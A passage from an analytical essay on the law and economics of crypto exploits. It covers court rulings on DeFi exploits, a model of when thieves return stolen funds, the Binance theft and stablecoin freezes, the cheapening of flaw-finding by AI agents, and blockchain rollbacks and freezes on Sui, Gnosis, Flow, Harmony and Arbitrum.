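She granted it on 16 November 2026. Chowdhary quotes her finding that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The relay never read them, so they could not have influenced it and were not material. She described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" and held that frustrating the spirit of MEV-Boost was not fraud. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she also said the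 bait orders contained no misrepresentation and that the brothers had not placed them on a regulated market with rules against such conduct.

The ruling ends the prosecution because, under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, the government cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has failed to agree. The government could appeal in Eisenberg's case because reversing Subramanian's ruling would only restore the jury's verdict.

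Clarke's reasoning is awkward because the relay's failure to check the two fields both let the brothers take the money and gave them a defence. If the relay had checked them, it would have refused to release the block, and the scheme would have failed. One can object that the signature as a whole did matter, since the relay would have released nothing without one, but Clarke's test was whether the false part of it had any effect.

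### Open functions and unauthorised access

Prosecutors can also treat an exploit as hacking. A Paris court had to decide whether that was correct in the case of Platypus, a DeFi service that lost about $8.5 million in February 2023. A young Frenchman borrowed $44 million in a flash loan, deposited it, and used the deposit as collateral to borrow almost as much of Platypus's own digital dollar. He then called an emergency function that let users withdraw their deposits. The function confirmed that his collateral covered his debt, then returned all the collateral without requiring him to repay the debt. He returned the flash loan and exchanged the borrowed coins for other people's money. His own program also contained a mistake, which left most of that money stuck in it.

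The man told the court that he was an ethical hacker who had intended to return the funds for a 10% reward. In December 2023 the court acquitted him and his brother. It found that he had not broken into a computer system, because the contract was open to everyone, and that calling a badly written function was not the kind of deceit that French law requires for fraud.

Two weeks later, Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer, pleaded guilty in New York to computer fraud for two similar exploits. In July 2022 he had given one exchange's smart contract false price data, which made it pay him about $9 million in unearned fees. Later that month he used a flash loan to buy tokens from another service, Nirvana, without the price rising as it should have. He sold them back at the higher price and made $3.6 million, nearly everything Nirvana had. Prosecutors called his case the first conviction for hacking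 a smart contract. He was sentenced to three years in April 2024.

A guilty plea is weak evidence about the law, because no judge or jury tested whether Ahmed had a defence. The Nirvana exploit in particular looks much like the one in Paris, since both men called public functions that calculated the wrong amount. An American court might have doubted that calling such functions was unauthorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorised access to a gate that is either up or down, and a function that anybody may call looks like an open gate. But American law also punishes people who deliberately damage a computer by sending it instructions, even if they did not have to break in.

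Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian, faces that charge among others. In an indictment made public in February 2025, US prosecutors accuse him of taking about $65 million from two DeFi services, Indexed Finance in 2021 and KyberSwap in 2023. In both cases he allegedly borrowed large sums and traded in a way that made the software miscalculate prices. The wire fraud charge may face the same difficulty as Eisenberg's, because the trades were real. But prosecutors also accuse him of attempted extortion, for allegedly offering to return half of KyberSwap's money in exchange for control of the whole project. He could not defend himself against this charge by citing the code, because no smart contract permitted that demand. He was at large when prosecutors announced the case.

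### What decided the cases

| Case | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg, wire fraud | Conviction, then acquittal by the judge; government appealed | No false statement, and no terms of use to break |
| Eisenberg, commodities fraud and manipulation | Convictions thrown out; new trial possible | Venue: tried in the wrong district |
| Peraire-Bueno brothers | Mistrial, then acquittal by the judge | False data had no effect; no rules against the conduct |
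| Platypus | Acquittal | No intrusion and no deceit |
| Ahmed | Guilty plea, three years in prison | Computer fraud admitted, so no court tested the defence |
| Medjedovic | Indictment | Undecided; charges include damage to computers and extortion |

Defendants in these cases won when prosecutors could not prove an element of the particular crime charged. No court held that code permits whatever it fails to prevent. To prove fraud, prosecutors had to show a statement that was both false and material. Eisenberg's inflated price influenced Mango's software, but it was a real price. The false data in the Peraire-Buenos' signature influenced nothing. Ahmed's price data was false, and the contract paid him because of it. "The code allowed it" would be a poor answer to a fraud charge on facts like his, because getting a program to accept a forged document is still deception.

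The lack of terms of use helped both Eisenberg and the brothers. In *Quoine v B2C2*, too, an exchange lost because its terms gave it no power to cancel trades. In all three disputes, the people who built or ran the system could have written a rule beforehand but had not. A lending service could prohibit users from borrowing against a price they have manipulated and ask them to confirm that they have not done so. A false confirmation would be the kind of statement that was missing at Mango. Such a rule would give prosecutors some evidence to use, although anonymous users might ignore it and some would reach the smart contract without visiting the website where it appeared.

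The defence is weaker still when an exploit affects other markets. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that Subramanian treated Mango's code as relevant to what users could expect from each other on Mango, but not to Eisenberg's effect on prices elsewhere. Someone who bought MNGO at 50 cents on another exchange that afternoon had never agreed to Mango's rules, so even people who believe that code should bind those who accept it have no reason to apply it to that buyer. This limit matters for many exploits because oracle manipulation nearly always involves trading on another market.

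Exploiters still face legal risk despite the acquittals. Twelve jurors convicted Eisenberg on every count, and some of the Peraire-Bueno brothers' jurors would not acquit. The brothers waited two and a half years from indictment to acquittal. Clarke said she was not deciding whether they had acted morally or committed "uncharged crimes".

### Why the victims can still sue

An acquittal means the government did not prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show only that its version is more likely than not. The Supreme Court held in *Helvering v. Mitchell* (1938) that this difference allows a civil claim over the same events after an acquittal. The claimant may also rely on different law, such as unjust enrichment, which requires no false statement.

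In January 2023, well before Eisenberg's trial, two American regulators sued him for market manipulation, and Mango Labs, a company behind the service, sued to recover the $47 million he had kept. Mango Labs asked the court to set aside the settlement, arguing that the token holders had agreed under duress. Eisenberg held most of the depositors' money when they voted. A Canadian court also acted against Medjedovic long before his American indictment. In December 2021, after one of Indexed Finance's investors sued, an Ontario judge ordered him to preserve the tokens and issued a warrant for his arrest when he failed to appear.

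Mango's lack of terms protected Eisenberg from the fraud charge, but it could count against him in a civil court. Quoine's unjust enrichment claim failed because B2C2 had received the bitcoin under valid contracts. If Mango and its users had no contract, Eisenberg needs some other reason to keep the money. He could reply that the program was the contract, but a court might then ask whether he knew that the other side had made a mistake in it. In the public statement where he called his actions legal, he also conceded that Mango's developers might not have fully anticipated the consequences of their settings.

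## Whether the prospect of reversal deters exploits or invites them

The acquittals of Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers made prison look less likely for people who use code as written, but an exploiter also has to worry that somebody will take the money back. Supporters of override powers hope this worry will prevent some thefts. Defenders of finality expect more thefts, because people who count on a rescue will write worse code and put more money into it.

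### The thief's decision

Suppose a thief has just taken assets worth S. With probability r, somebody freezes or reverses the theft in time. Moving the assets out of reach costs a share d of their value, since people who buy stolen goods in a hurry pay less for them. P is the punishment the thief expects, expressed in money, and b is the bounty the victim offers for the return of the assets. The thief does better by keeping them if

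(1 − r)(1 − d)S − P > b.

Take a theft of $100 million, a discount of 12% and a bounty of $10 million. Keeping the money is then worth the following, in millions of dollars:

| Chance of reversal | No punishment expected | Expected punishment of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | −11.2 |

An even chance of reversal halves the expected value of the theft to 44, but a thief who fears no punishment still keeps the money because the bounty is only 10. The bounty becomes the better choice only when the chance of reversal exceeds about 89%. An expected punishment of 20 lowers that threshold to about 66%, so a modest fear of arrest can make up for a much lower chance of reversal.

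This condition applies to a thief who already has the money. Someone deciding whether to attack compares the cost of finding a flaw with the better of two options, keeping the money or returning it for the bounty. Even if reversal were certain, that person could still expect $10 million for returning the assets. As long as victims pay bounties to people who steal first, a high r can therefore lead thieves to return what they took without deterring the theft.

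### Returns that nobody could force

Some thieves have returned money that nobody could have taken back. On 13 March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million from Euler, a DeFi lending service. One of Euler's functions let users donate part of their deposit to the service's reserves without checking whether the rest still covered their debts. The attacker used a flash loan to build up a large deposit and a large debt, then donated enough of the deposit to make the account insolvent. The attacker's second account then took over the debt and the remaining collateral at the discount Euler offered to anyone who cleared up a bad loan.

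Euler's developers offered to let the attacker keep 10% if they returned the rest within 24 hours. Otherwise the developers would pay $1 million for information leading to an arrest. When the deadline passed, they announced the reward. The attacker sent some of the ether to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where funds came from, but began returning money a few days later. By early April the attacker had apologized and Euler had recovered nearly everything.

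The attacker held ether and DAI, a digital dollar that no company can freeze, so r was close to zero. Assuming a 12% loss in laundering, keeping the money was worth about $173 million, compared with a bounty of about $20 million. Returning the money makes sense in the model only if the attacker considered the risk of punishment as bad as losing more than $150 million, expected to lose far more than 12% in laundering, or cared about something other than money.

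The partial return of bitcoin taken from the Liquid Network in September 2026 raises the same puzzle. Liquid is a separate ledger on which traders use tokens backed by bitcoin. According to TRM Labs' *2026’s Biggest Hack To Date* (2026), the attackers used a software bug to create about 4,000 unbacked tokens and exchanged them for real bitcoin worth $319 million, all within 36 minutes. They then claimed in a Bitcoin transaction message to be "whitehats", hackers who break in to expose flaws. The Block's *Liquid Network attacker returns 3,400 BTC after bug fix* (2026) reports that they returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept about 598.5, worth some $47 million. Nobody can freeze bitcoin either. If the attackers feared no punishment and cared only about money, returning 85% of the bitcoin would make sense only if they expected to lose that much in laundering.

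Observers disagreed similarly about the 2021 theft of about $600 million from Poly Network, a service for moving assets between blockchains. The thief returned nearly all of it and, according to Fortune (2021), declined a $500,000 reward. Blockworks' *Poly Network Hacker Returns $600 Million, Offered $500,000 Bug Bounty* describes a debate over whether the hackers were honest or had simply found so much money too hard to launder. These cases show that stolen money can be returned even when no one has the power to reverse the theft. They are poor evidence of how often thieves give money back, because thieves who quietly launder it do not negotiate in public.

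### Paying for rescue without paying for theft

The Liquid attackers called the bitcoin they kept a "bounty", according to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers steal $320M in bitcoin from Liquid Network* (2026). Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, thought a reward negotiated this way looked "more like extortion than white-hat hacking". Cointelegraph's *Liquid Recovers 85% of Bitcoin Withdrawn in Exploit* quotes him and notes that neither Liquid nor its developer had publicly described the missing bitcoin as a bounty. Cointelegraph's *Verus bridge exploiter returns $8.5M after bounty offer* describes a deal in which the thief returned 75% and kept the rest.

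A researcher who privately reports a flaw usually gets much less than a thief who negotiates to keep part of the money, because most bounty programmes set a maximum. If the maximum is $1 million and thieves can negotiate for 15% of a $100 million theft, the researcher would earn $14 million more by stealing first. A company could announce that it will never bargain with thieves, but once the money is gone, getting 85% back is better than getting nothing. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. The victim's promise not to prosecute also offers less protection than it appears to, as Eisenberg discovered after settling with Mango.

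The Security Alliance, a non-profit group of blockchain security specialists, tried to separate rescue from theft in its Safe Harbor agreement. A service adopts the agreement before any exploit and publishes the address where rescuers must send funds, the size of the reward and whether rescuers must identify themselves. Once an exploit is under way, outsiders may use the same flaw to take the remaining money before the attacker does. They normally have 72 hours to hand it over. In return, the service promises not to sue them. Balancer's terms for rescuers came from this agreement.

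The agreement rewards people for joining an exploit that someone else began, so starting one should not earn a reward. But one person could start the attack from one address and "rescue" the remaining funds from another, which is a reason to require a rescuer's legal name. Balancer pays at most $1 million, which is too little to tempt many people into staging a rescue, but also too little to persuade someone who has already stolen $100 million to return it. In the example without punishment, that thief would accept $1 million only if the chance of reversal were about 99%. The agreement also cannot bind prosecutors, so a rescuer still has to trust them to recognise a rescue.

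### The Binance theft and the price of escaping a freeze

The largest cryptocurrency theft on record provides a rare estimate of d. On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance first said that hackers may have compromised an engineer's laptop and used it to approve withdrawals (Matthews, 2026, *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*). TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) likewise points to a compromise of the systems that signed transactions for the exchange's online wallets. The thieves did not need a flaw in a smart contract, because the blockchains received valid signatures and carried out the transactions. Nobody argues that Binance agreed to this result, so the case can be used to study how thieves respond to reversal without the usual dispute over whether reversal is fair.

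Some of the loot was bitcoin and ether, which no issuer controls. Billions more were in stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem for a dollar each. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can block any address from moving their tokens. According to Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), the thieves moved $500 million of stablecoins into a wallet set up to exchange them for assets that nobody could freeze. Over nearly 20 minutes, the wallet swapped $325 million of them for $285 million in ether. Ten minutes later, the thieves sent the remaining $175 million to other wallets. The first freezes caught that $175 million at 5:14 p.m. Eastern Time, less than an hour after the theft began.

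The newsletter *Binance’s $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) took the two figures from this swap and called the difference the price of "regulatory exit":

1 − 285/325 ≈ 12.3%.

It also notes that the discount reflects the size and urgency of the trade and the risk of dealing with the other side, as well as the fear of a freeze. Cryptocurrency prices were also falling, so the value of the ether depends on the minute it is measured. The 12% discount is therefore only a rough guide to what this thief was willing to pay to avoid a freeze. If the swap removes all risk of a freeze, it leaves $88 of every $100 for certain, while holding the stablecoins leaves $100(1 − r) on average, where r is the chance of a freeze. Swapping is better if the thief thinks that chance is above about 12%.

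The threat of a freeze cost the thieves $215 million of that $500 million, with $40 million lost to the discount and $175 million caught. The $40 million went to the other side of the trades or was lost as the purchases pushed up the price of ether, and none of it went back to Binance's customers.

Across the whole theft, Tether froze more than $1.5 billion and Circle about $825 million. Smaller issuers froze tens of millions each, and Arbitrum's security council took back about $30 million. Chainalysis put the total frozen at $2.8 billion and TRM Labs at $2.7 billion. Binance put it at roughly $3 billion, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin. Together, the frozen and retained sums come to less than $6.4 billion. One likely reason is that such totals include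 rarely traded tokens at prices no thief could get for them, as White (2026) explained about an early estimate in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance*.

By any of these counts, the freezes saved a lot of money, but they did not deter the theft. Both TRM Labs and Chainalysis attribute it to TraderTraitor, a hacking unit of the North Korean state. Its members have little reason to fear an American court, and no plausible bounty could come close to $2.4 billion. Also, only some of the assets in Binance's wallets could be frozen. If r is close to one for stablecoins and zero for bitcoin, a thief who can take both will still attack for the bitcoin.

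Thieves who expect a freeze also have a reason to spread the damage. After the theft of almost $300 million from Kelp DAO in April 2026, the hackers deposited about $200 million of the stolen tokens with Aave, the largest DeFi lending service, and borrowed another cryptocurrency against them, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Hack Sparks $9 Billion Outflows From Top DeFi Lender* (2026). They could then leave with the borrowed assets, while Aave's depositors were unsure what the collateral was worth. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reports that the laundering picked up shortly after Arbitrum froze some of the money held on its network. The timing is consistent with the thieves hurrying to avoid further freezes, though they would have laundered the money eventually.

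### A market that prices the risk of reversal

The firms that bought stolen stablecoins from the Binance thieves took on the risk of a freeze, apparently without checking where the tokens had come from. *R-Pool and Settlement Markets for Recoverable ERC-20R Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a market in which buyers take on such a risk deliberately and charge for it. It is meant for reversible ERC-20R tokens, which most DeFi services would refuse until the dispute period, such as 24 hours, is over. Someone who has just been paid in these tokens can wait a day or sell them to an R-Pool for slightly fewer ordinary tokens.

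Investors supply the pool with ordinary tokens and bear the loss if a reversal later takes back the reversible tokens it bought. Several rating firms look at the seller's address, its past transactions and the amount, and each proposes an exchange rate. A rater that estimates a 40% chance of reversal might propose 0.6 ordinary tokens for each reversible one. The pool uses the median, so one careless or dishonest rater has little influence. Raters must also invest in the pool, so they lose money if they rate risky tokens as safe. They also lose business if they overstate the risk.

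The rate also depends on how many tokens in the pool are past their reversal period. If R is the median rating, s the number of these settled tokens and v the number of all tokens in the pool, the seller receives

R × min(1, s/(κv))

ordinary tokens for each reversible one, where κ is a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose κ is 0.5 and a payment carries a 2% risk. While at least half the pool is settled, the seller gets 0.98. If only 30% is settled, the seller gets 0.98 × 0.6, or about 0.59. Most people would prefer to wait a day, and by then many of the pool's other tokens will have settled too.

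A thief would want to use such a pool because a later reversal would hurt its investors instead of the thief. The raters should notice a recent theft, and the pool should then refuse the trade. But a thief could obtain a good rating before stealing. To prevent this, every address has a counter that goes up by one whenever tokens enter or leave, and a rating is valid only while the counter stays the same. The arrival of the stolen tokens therefore cancels the rating. The same rule stops honest people from using the pool in the middle of a flash loan, a limitation Wang and colleagues accept as necessary.

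Making stolen assets harder to sell deters thieves just as making them easier to recover does, because d and r enter the thief's calculation in the same way. If careful buyers had raised the discount from 12% to 50%, a thief with $100 million and an even chance of reversal would have expected $25 million instead of $44 million. This doesn't require undoing a completed payment, but someone has to spot the theft within minutes, and honest sellers with unusual histories would also get worse prices.

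Raters would have to allow for false claims as well as thefts. Suppose a buyer pays a supplier 60, receives the part and then reports the payment as stolen. If judges wrongly believe such reports with probability q, and a failed report costs the buyer a stake k, lying pays when

60q > (1 − q)k.

At q = 0.1, a stake of 7 is enough to make lying unprofitable on average. At q = 0.3, the stake must be about 26, which a real victim who has just lost everything may be unable to raise. A power to reverse thefts therefore creates a new way to steal unless its holders are good at recognising lies.

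### Less care when others will pay

Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a $2 million audit would reduce the chance of a $100 million theft from 5% to 1%. The audit is worth buying because it reduces the expected loss by $4 million. But if the designers expect outsiders to cover 60% of any loss, the audit saves them only $1.6 million, so they skip it. The designers and outsiders together are then $2 million worse off on average.

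Designers can sometimes take less care without doing harm, just as people who usually get their stolen bicycles back can sensibly buy cheaper locks. If a freeze takes the money from the thief and returns it at little cost, designers who rely on it waste nobody's money. Relying on a rescue is wasteful when the rescuers pay with their own money or when a freeze hurts bystanders.

A bailout is worse than a freeze in this respect, because it reduces the victim's loss without reducing the thief's gain. Tether provided one in April 2026, after hackers linked to North Korea took $285 million from the exchange Drift. It put up $127.5 million in loans and grants, and Fortune (2026) described Tether as a "lender of last resort". Designers who expect such help will take less care, and the help gives thieves no reason to hold back. Binance, by contrast, drew mostly on its own money, including its insurance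 funds, to cover about 90% of the affected amount within two days. Binance therefore still has reason to be careful, though its customers now have less reason to ask how it guards their coins.

A company could try to make people careful again by promising never to rescue anyone, but few people would believe it would keep that promise when the victim is large. In early 2026 Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said the company would not freeze its tokens without a court order or direction from law enforcement. *Masks Off* (Torpey, 2026) notes that in October Circle acted within roughly an hour of the first stolen transfers. Circle cited coordination with law enforcement, so it may have kept to its policy. Still, critics had accused it of acting slowly or not at all after smaller thefts, and customers of a very large exchange can reasonably expect faster help than those of a small one.

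Elem and Talmon's figures are consistent with this, since people mostly intervened in large cases. If r, the chance of reversal, rises with the size of the theft, thieves should turn to smaller targets. With a 10% chance of reversal, a $10 million theft is worth 0.9 × 0.88 × 10, or $7.9 million. With a 90% chance, a $100 million theft is worth $8.8 million, only slightly more. By early September 2026, TRM Labs had counted 333 thefts that year, already a record. The typical theft was smaller than before, and losses totaled $1.73 billion. Rescues of large victims could be one cause of this pattern, but so could better security at large companies or cheaper ways of finding flaws in small ones. The Binance theft that followed was more than three times the $1.73 billion total.

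### What changes when AI finds the flaws

Before 2025, finding a new flaw in a smart contract usually took an expert days or weeks. Several measurements suggest that AI has made it far cheaper. In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a simulated test in which AI agents examined 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two flaws, together worth $3,694 to an attacker. Running one of the models on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1,738 per flaw and a little over a dollar per contract. EVMbench, a test that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published in February 2026, gave AI agents contracts with known flaws in an isolated environment. The best model exploited about 72% of them, compared with about 32% for a model released six months earlier.

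Let C be the cost of finding a usable flaw. Leaving bounties aside, an attack pays if (1 − r)(1 − d)S − P is greater than C. Suppose an expert's time costs $100,000 per flaw and the thief fears no punishment. If the chance of reversal, r, is 50%, thefts above about $227,000 are worthwhile. Raising r to 90% lifts this minimum to about $1.1 million. If AI lowers the cost per flaw to $1,738, the two minimums fall to about $4,000 and $20,000. A thief with AI who faces a 90% chance of reversal will therefore attack targets that the expert would have ignored at 50%. In practice, r will be close to zero for thefts this small, because no council will meet to consider reversing a $20,000 theft.

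Developers can use the same tools, and at a dollar or so per contract they have little excuse for not checking their code before release. This does not help much with old contracts that nobody can change. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) found that the economics favour attackers for contracts already in use. If one contract in a thousand has a flaw, an attacker breaks even when a flaw is worth about $6,000, while an honest searcher who earns a bounty of a tenth of the money at risk needs a flaw worth about $60,000. Larger bounties for private reports would narrow this gap without rewarding anyone for stealing first, as payments to thieves do.

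Some services responded to the Binance theft by trying to reduce how much a thief can take before anyone notices. Claims Journal's *A $6 Billion Hack Puts Crypto’s Wall Street Rebellion on Trial* (2026) reports that the DeFi provider Unit introduced delays on deposits and withdrawals, and that members of Aave's community asked for limits on how fast money can flow. In the same article, Tarun Chitra, who runs the risk-modelling firm Gauntlet, argues that AI adds to the pressure for such controls by making attacks harder to contain. If only 10% of a $100 million pool can leave in an hour and its operators stop the attack within that hour, S falls to $10 million, however little the thief spent finding the flaw. The limit also makes honest users wait to withdraw large sums, which they will notice most in a panic, when everybody wants to leave at once.

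## What happened to trust in systems that did and did not reverse

Honest users lose some time and money to delays and freezes. Defenders of finality expect a greater harm, that people will stop trusting any system whose operators have once undone a result. The letter attributed to The DAO's attacker predicted that a fork would permanently ruin confidence in Ethereum. Since 2016, the people who run several other blockchains have frozen, seized or erased balances after an exploit, while others have refused to, so the prediction can be checked against what happened.

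### What would count as evidence

A loss of confidence should be visible in what people do. Depositors would withdraw their money, the system's token would lose value compared with similar tokens, and developers would leave to build elsewhere. Confidence could also decline more slowly if operators used their power again for weaker reasons, until users no longer believed it had any limit.

An exploit can cause most of this without any reversal. After the April 2026 theft from Kelp DAO, a service that issues tokens backed by staked ether, users withdrew nearly $6 billion from Aave, where the thieves had left stolen tokens as collateral. Aave's own token fell by almost 20%, according to *Aave Liquidates Kelp Hacker Positions*. The theft and the bad loans explain those losses well enough. But part of the loot was frozen two days after the theft, so anyone who simply compared the weeks before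 and after would blame the freeze.

A fair test of a reversal's effect needs two comparisons. Suppose a chain's token falls by 30% in the week of an exploit and a reversal, while similar tokens fall by 10%. The 20-point gap combines the effects of the exploit and the reversal. If another chain's token fell by 28% after a similar exploit that nobody reversed, the first chain's reversal could account for only about 2 points, but such a close match hardly ever exists.

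Users' expectations also complicate the test. Let t be the share of a token's value that would disappear if users were certain that somebody could intervene, and p the probability they already give to that being possible. The price then already includes a discount of tp, and a reversal that makes users certain lowers it by another t(1 − p). If t is 5%, the further fall is 4% if users thought intervention unlikely (p = 0.2) but only 0.5% if they took it for granted (p = 0.9). A small fall may therefore mean that users expected the reversal rather than approved of it. Elem and Talmon suggest that chains built for regulated businesses could be worth more with an override power than without one, which would make t negative for those chains.

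Elem and Talmon scored forum and Twitter posts on a scale from −1 to 1, which gives a rough measure of approval. Posts about StakeWise's recovery of stolen tokens averaged +0.210. General Twitter discussions scored +0.236 when they were about recovering money and −0.128 when they were about emergency pauses. People seem to like getting money back more than being stopped from moving it. But people can post approval without risking any money, and Elem and Talmon did not track deposits or prices after the interventions.

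The main interventions were as follows.

| Case | Who decided | How fast | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, 2016 (The DAO) | Miners and users, after a poll | 33 days | Moved ether to a refund contract |
| Sui, May 2025 (theft from the exchange Cetus) | Validators, then a vote by stake | Vote within nine days | Moved $162 million to a shared wallet |
| Gnosis Chain, late 2025 (Balancer exploit) | A bridge board and validators, then a hard fork | About 30 days | Recovered $9.4 million |
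| Flow, December 2025 (counterfeit tokens) | Validators and a governance council | Within the month | Destroyed counterfeits and restricted 1,060 addresses |
| Arbitrum, April 2026 (Kelp DAO) | A security council | About two days | Froze 30,766 ether |
| Harmony, August 2026 (forged tokens) | Developers and validators | Plan within six days | Planned to discard every later block |
| Arbitrum, October 2026 (Binance) | The same council | About four hours | Froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB |

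### Ethereum, its twin and its later refusals

Ethereum and Ethereum Classic are the closest to a matched pair, since they shared every block until the fork. Ethereum became the main platform for DeFi, while Ethereum Classic remained far smaller.

Ethereum Classic's small size also made its ledger less secure. Its community had refused to alter the ledger's history for The DAO's investors, but the network relied on proof of work and had so few miners that outsiders could gather more computing power than all of them and alter it themselves. Attackers did this for profit in January 2019 and three times in August 2020. They replaced recent blocks with their own and in some cases spent the same coins twice.

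This disproves the letter's prediction, but it is poor evidence that the fork helped Ethereum. The Ethereum Foundation put its money and people into the forked chain, and most developers and applications followed. Ethereum Classic would probably have struggled under those conditions regardless of its principles.

Ethereum's record since then is also relevant to the fear that one reversal leads to the next. Blockworks' *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke* lists several large losses after which nobody intervened, including about $180 million locked in Parity wallets in 2017, $620 million stolen from the Ronin bridge in 2022 and $1.5 billion stolen from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The Bybit thieves compromised the computers of the people who signed transactions for the exchange's wallets. They soon moved the ether, so undoing the theft would have meant cancelling every Ethereum transaction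 made after it.

The refusal after Bybit may therefore show only that a reversal had become impractical. Parity is a better test of restraint, because the ether was frozen and no thief held it, so a fork would have taken nothing from anyone. Ethereum's users still did not fork to recover it, even though Gavin Wood, a co-founder of Ethereum, was among those affected. A Blockworks opinion piece argues that after this, nobody could expect Bybit to be treated better.

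THORChain, a network that people use to swap assets between blockchains, offers much less assurance. A vote by its operators on reopening trading after a halt passed by only 19 to 18, so neither thieves nor honest users can be confident about the next vote. The network is useful to thieves because they can swap an asset that somebody might freeze for one that nobody can. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) refers to an earlier report that the Binance thieves had moved out 80% of their stolen SOL, Solana's currency, and exchanged it for bitcoin through THORChain.

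### Sui and Gnosis Chain

On 22 May 2025 an attacker used fake tokens and an arithmetic flaw to distort prices at Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, and took about $223 million. Sui's validators added the attacker's addresses to a list in their configuration files and restarted their computers, which then rejected any transaction from those addresses. This froze $162 million, but about $61 million was already gone. Bybit's *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025) found that Sui's software had included this blocking feature since April 2023. According to Bybit, the public learned of it only when the validators used it.

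Returning the frozen money to Cetus's users required new software that could move it without the attacker's signature, and the validators put the question to a vote weighted by stake. The Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral, and votes representing 90.9% of the stake were in favour. The money went to a wallet that needed four of six signatures. Cetus, the Foundation and the security firm OtterSec held the keys.

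The abstention made the vote more credible, because the Foundation was a party to the rescue. But voters decided only what to do with money that validators had already frozen. Nobody had asked them beforehand whether validators should have a blocklist that outsiders could not read. In the price model, p was low for anyone who had not studied the code, so any loss of trust in Sui should have been easy to see.

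On 4 July, six weeks after the theft, the developers of Aptos, a rival blockchain that uses the same programming language as Sui, added a freeze power like Sui's, even though they could have advertised that Aptos had none. They presumably thought their users would worry more about theft than about a blocklist, although their list is also private and takes effect only when validators restart.

Gnosis Chain went through similar stages more slowly. After the Balancer exploit of November 2025, the board that governs its bridge to other chains temporarily stopped major tokens from leaving, and a soft fork froze the stolen assets. In December, the community approved a hard fork that recovered $9.4 million. Elem and Talmon point out that people could see this as both protection for users and a worrying precedent.

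In January 2026 Gnosis co-founder Friederike Ernst described factors the team might consider before intervening again. These included the type and novelty of the exploit, whether the service had been audited, what it had claimed about its own security and how much of the chain's money was affected. Elem and Talmon then proposed on the Gnosis forum that the community publish a threshold for each factor before the next incident. Supporters of limited override powers also want such limits published in advance, but here the power was first used before anyone had discussed its limits in such detail, so someone who deposited money in October 2025 could not have known them.

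### Flow and Harmony plan to go back in time

An attacker created counterfeit tokens on Flow and extracted about $3.9 million. Flow's validators halted the network and then, in December 2025, considered rolling the whole chain back to a point before the attack.

Particle.news' *Flow Abandons Rollback After $3.9M Exploit, Starts Phased Recovery* says that bridge operators and legal advisers opposed the rollback. The reason is that a rollback would undo only Flow's side of a transfer between chains. Suppose Ana moved 100 tokens from Flow to Ethereum after the point to which Flow would be rolled back. The rollback would return 100 tokens to her on Flow but leave the 100 she already had on Ethereum, so she would own 200. Ben, who moved 100 tokens in the other direction, would lose them on Flow without getting them back on Ethereum. Somebody would have to find and correct every such transfer.

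Flow's validators dropped the rollback plan and kept the legitimate history. They temporarily restricted 1,060 addresses, less than 0.01% of all accounts, and a community council destroyed the counterfeit tokens within limits set by the validators. The forum posts that Elem and Talmon scored were fairly supportive, averaging +0.167. Nobody knows how users would have reacted to the rollback, but partners with money and records outside Flow stopped it for practical reasons.

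Harmony's developers reached the opposite conclusion in August 2026. Harmony is a blockchain divided into two connected chains, called shards. An attacker reused receipts for transfers between the shards, which created new ONE tokens each time without removing any from the sender. Rekt's *Harmony* says an analyst first estimated the forgery at about 4 billion tokens, or 26% of the reported supply. The figure soon rose to 3.01 trillion. If the original supply was about 15 billion, genuine tokens were then roughly half a percent of the total.

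According to Crowdfund Insider's *Harmony Protocol Plans Network Rollback After Token Forgery Exploit* (2026), the developers considered but rejected destroying the forged tokens, blocking certain wallets, replaying only the legitimate transactions and moving everyone to a new token. The Block's *Harmony plans pre-attack rollback after exploiter forged 3 trillion ONE tokens* (2026) reports that the developers had traced nearly all of the forged tokens but could not safely destroy many of them, because they had passed through exchanges and shared pools and mixed with honest users' holdings.

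On 17 August Harmony's developers announced that validators would return both shards to 23:25:37 UTC on 11 August, just before the first confirmed forgery. *Harmony Proposes Rollback To Resolve Hack That Forged Trillions of Tokens* (Castro, 2026) reports that the rollback would discard 109,126 regular transactions and 315 staking transactions. By Harmony's own analysis, 96% of the affected transactions were automated, mostly by trading bots, which leaves more than 4,000 that may have been payments between people. Rekt cautions that deciding on a rollback is not the same as carrying it out, so Harmony is evidence of how people choose a remedy but not yet of what happens afterwards.

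Doing nothing would not have preserved trust in Harmony's currency, because 99.5% of it was forged and there was little trust left to protect. Flow could use a smaller remedy partly because its validators had halted the network. On Harmony, honest users and bots kept trading after the forgery, and each trade made a targeted remedy harder and a rollback more destructive. A brief early halt affects everybody, but it can avoid a much larger intervention later.

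### Arbitrum's council acts twice

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and relies on Ethereum for its security. Holders of its ARB token, known together as Arbitrum DAO, govern it by voting. The DAO has a Security Council of 12 members, any nine of whom can change the network's core contracts in an emergency.

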